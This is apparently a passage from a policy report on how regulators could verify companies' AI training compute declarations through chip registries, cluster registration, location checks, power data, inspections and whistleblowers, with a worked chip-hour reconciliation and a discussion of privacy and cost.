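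*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the compute rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that all of them relied on companies' own figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed all its relevant runs.

### Records of the hardware itself

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The table's last column follows those ratings where they exist. The rating for whistleblowing comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

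| Record | What it can reveal | Where it stops working | Does it cover chips already sold? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and ownership registry | Who bought which chips | When chips change hands unrecorded | Only if sellers or owners report past sales | Near-term |
| Cluster registration | Where chips are installed together | Below the registration limit | Yes | Not rated |
| Location checks | A chip's approximate location | When a chip can't or doesn't respond | Some newer models | Near-term, in software |
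| Power and satellite data | Large sites that draw steady power | When a site resembles an ordinary building | Yes | Usable now for rough detection |
| Inspection | Which chips are present and what their logs contain | When the inspector has no address | Yes | Usable now |
| Whistleblowing | Undeclared sites and false figures | When few people know about the work | Yes | Usable now |

#### Sales and ownership registries

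A registry would give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from manufacture to disposal. Ansari considers this manageable because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. With a complete registry, an analyst could look up the customer's 7,300 H100s and calculate the most computation they could have performed. The registry would not show whether the customer used them for training, or at all.

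Chips already sold are harder to trace. Manufacturers have their old invoices, but the buyer listed may be a company that assembles and resells servers. Epoch AI warns that its sales-based estimates have this weakness, and that weeks or months can pass between delivery and first use. Smuggled chips have no reliable records. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, about 14 times the number of chips in the customer's cluster.

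A registry also needs every major manufacturer to cooperate. By the end of 2025, Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on rated speed. A registry run by the United States and its allies would probably miss most of Huawei's chips.

#### Registering clusters

A regulator can require owners to register any site with more than a set amount of hardware, instead of following each chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest version. Under the agreement, led by the United States and China, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

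The limit is so low that a single unmonitored site within it would be almost useless for a prohibited run. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so they would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The customer's cluster is more than 450 times the limit. Several small sites can still work together, so Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* would add a limit on memory.

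Scher and colleagues designed this limit to stop the development of AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. A regulator that only wants an accurate total could set it higher. Eighty H100s running all year perform about 10^24 FLOP, the reporting trigger suggested earlier for clouds, so a limit of 80 would treat owned and rented chips alike. If owners outside the largest companies hold the equivalent of 4 million H100s, a limit of 80 would require at most 50,000 registrations, compared with 250,000 for a limit of 16. Both figures would be lower in practice because many owners have far more chips than either limit.

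Registration works as easily for old chips as for new ones, because whoever has the chips must register them. Its weakness is that it, too, relies on those holders to declare what they have. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find unregistered clusters through supply-chain records, power data, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

#### Location checks

A server can check how far away a chip could be by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

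The H100 has a protected area that could answer such challenges, so software might add the check to chips already in use. Most older models lack this feature. The check is most useful for export control, where regulators need to know whether a chip has left the country. It is of little use for measuring a domestic training run, because a chip's location doesn't show how heavily it was used or for whom. But if a registered chip stops replying, the regulator has a reason to ask its owner what happened to it.

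#### Power and satellite data

The customer's 7,300 H100s would draw about 5 megawatts at full power. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the site would draw about 10 megawatts, as much as about 8,000 households. The electricity supplier would have a record of a customer that size but might not know that the building contained AI chips. Ansari notes that power data can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

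Satellites are better suited to much larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public directory, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, at 86 sites. Those sites average at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, around 14 times as many as the customer's cluster. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, too little to stand out in satellite images or to a power company.

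#### Inspections and whistleblowers

An inspector can count the machines, compare serial numbers with a registry and read the training logs. Ansari sees no technical barrier to inspections, but they take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day. They work best for confirming a site already known from another record.

Employees may reveal a site that appears in no records. The EU now has a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and SB 53 protects employees who report safety violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. More people would know about a cluster of 7,300 chips, which needs builders, technicians and engineers, than about a couple of servers, which may need only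 one person.

#### Meters on the chips

The most direct solution would be for each chip to keep a tamper-resistant count of its own operations. The H100 has performance counters, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's basic software. They could help check a cooperative owner's figures. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If that is right, work that began now would not give broad coverage before 2032.

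### Using several records together

Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, divide the problem into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declared computing took place as the developer described, and the second is to confirm that no undeclared computing took place on known or hidden machines. Cloud invoices help with known machines, but finding hidden ones requires evidence from outside the companies involved.

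They describe six layers of evidence, which they intend to be largely independent: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a trusted computer, then check that the declared work added up to the total computing implied by the power readings.

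Independent checks are valuable because a company would have to evade all of them to hide a cluster. If three independent checks each had a 60% chance of finding an undeclared cluster, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. In practice, checks often fail together, so the real figure would be lower. For example, a company with few staff and no outside contractors would be harder to catch through both whistleblowers and interviews.

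The layers that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems. A national regulator has an easier task, because most of the companies it regulates want to keep operating legally. Baker and colleagues' framework covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The customer's cluster is large enough to be covered, but a much smaller one would not be.

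### A worked reconciliation

The records can be combined in a single subtraction:

unexplained remainder = declared total − provider totals − the most that registered owned chips could have done

Suppose the customer declares the full 10^26 FLOP, but only 5,000 of its 7,300 H100s are in the registry. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP that the clouds recorded still leaves about 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the declared total unexplained, so some chips are missing from the records.

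That conclusion depends on the utilisation figure. The next table applies the same utilisation to the clouds and the owned chips and gives all amounts in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Utilisation | Declared | Providers | Registered owned chips | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 3.75 | 0.85 | 5.40 |
| 38% | 10 | 7.13 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 10 | 7.50 | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| 42% | 10 | 7.88 | 1.79 | 0.33 |
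| 60% | 10 | 11.25 | 2.56 | −3.81 |

Across the usual range of 20% to 60%, the remainder could be anywhere from negative to more than half the run. If measurements narrow the range to 38% to 42%, the remainder stays positive, but its size still varies almost fourfold. The EU's 30% margin on the declared total adds an uncertainty of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in each direction, nearly four times the remainder.

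Doing the subtraction in chip-hours removes most of this uncertainty, because the analyst doesn't need to know utilisation to convert hours into FLOP. The customer used 70 million H100 hours, the clouds billed for 52.5 million, and 5,000 chips can supply at most 12 million in 100 days. The remaining 5.5 million hours are equivalent to about 2,300 H100s running throughout, which are missing from the registry. If the sites used different chips, the analyst would need to weight the hours by chip speed before subtracting.

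The remainder is a minimum because the calculation assumes that all the hours at the clouds and on the registered chips went into this one model. If the customer spent a fifth of its cloud hours serving users, only 42 million went into training, and the remainder rises to 16 million hours.

The subtraction is much less useful when the developer understates its total. If it declared only the 52.5 million cloud hours, the remainder would be −12 million, meaning that the 5,000 registered chips had 12 million hours of capacity that the declared training didn't need. This is normal, since companies use their own chips for many things. The analyst would have to ask what those chips were doing and check the answer against the electricity bill. At full load for 100 days, the chips would use about 8.4 GWh, and the whole building perhaps 17 GWh. With a bill of that size, the developer could hardly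 claim that the chips were idle, but it could still claim that they were doing something other than training.

If the customer left the whole cluster out of both the declaration and the registry, the remainder would be zero and the accounts would seem to balance. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the customer, such as a sales invoice, electricity records or an employee's report, could expose the omission. A compute estimate based on the number of model parameters and training tokens could also raise suspicion, but the customer supplies those numbers too.

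### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Registration and inspection would burden many owners who will never train a large model. A university with 100 H100s would exceed a limit of 80, though it would need 80 years at 40% utilisation to perform 10^26 FLOP. The best way to reduce this burden is to require very little of small owners. An annual form listing the address, chip models and number of chips would be enough for the reconciliation, and inspectors could concentrate on sites that could have done a substantial share of a large run.

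Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring what chips do than to recording who has them. A list of hardware contains no code or personal data. Sensors, traffic recorders and detailed logs could reveal much more, and Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. Confidential computing might let a company prove its total compute without revealing the work behind it. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that the versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs that run on several chips at once, so a regulator who needs answers now would have to look at some records directly.

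Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the size and location of their clusters secret. A central registry of this information would be valuable to competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing, vetting any monitoring devices thoroughly, and requiring several parties to approve enforcement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement risks leaking sensitive information and would impose costs on industry. They think the danger from advanced AI justifies those drawbacks, but this won't persuade people who doubt the danger.

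The broadest objection, which Ansari attributes to a critic named Mueller, is that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require control over computing infrastructure in general. This is a serious problem for a treaty that has to find every small cluster in the world, but much less of one for a regulator checking whether a named developer has counted a 10-megawatt data centre.
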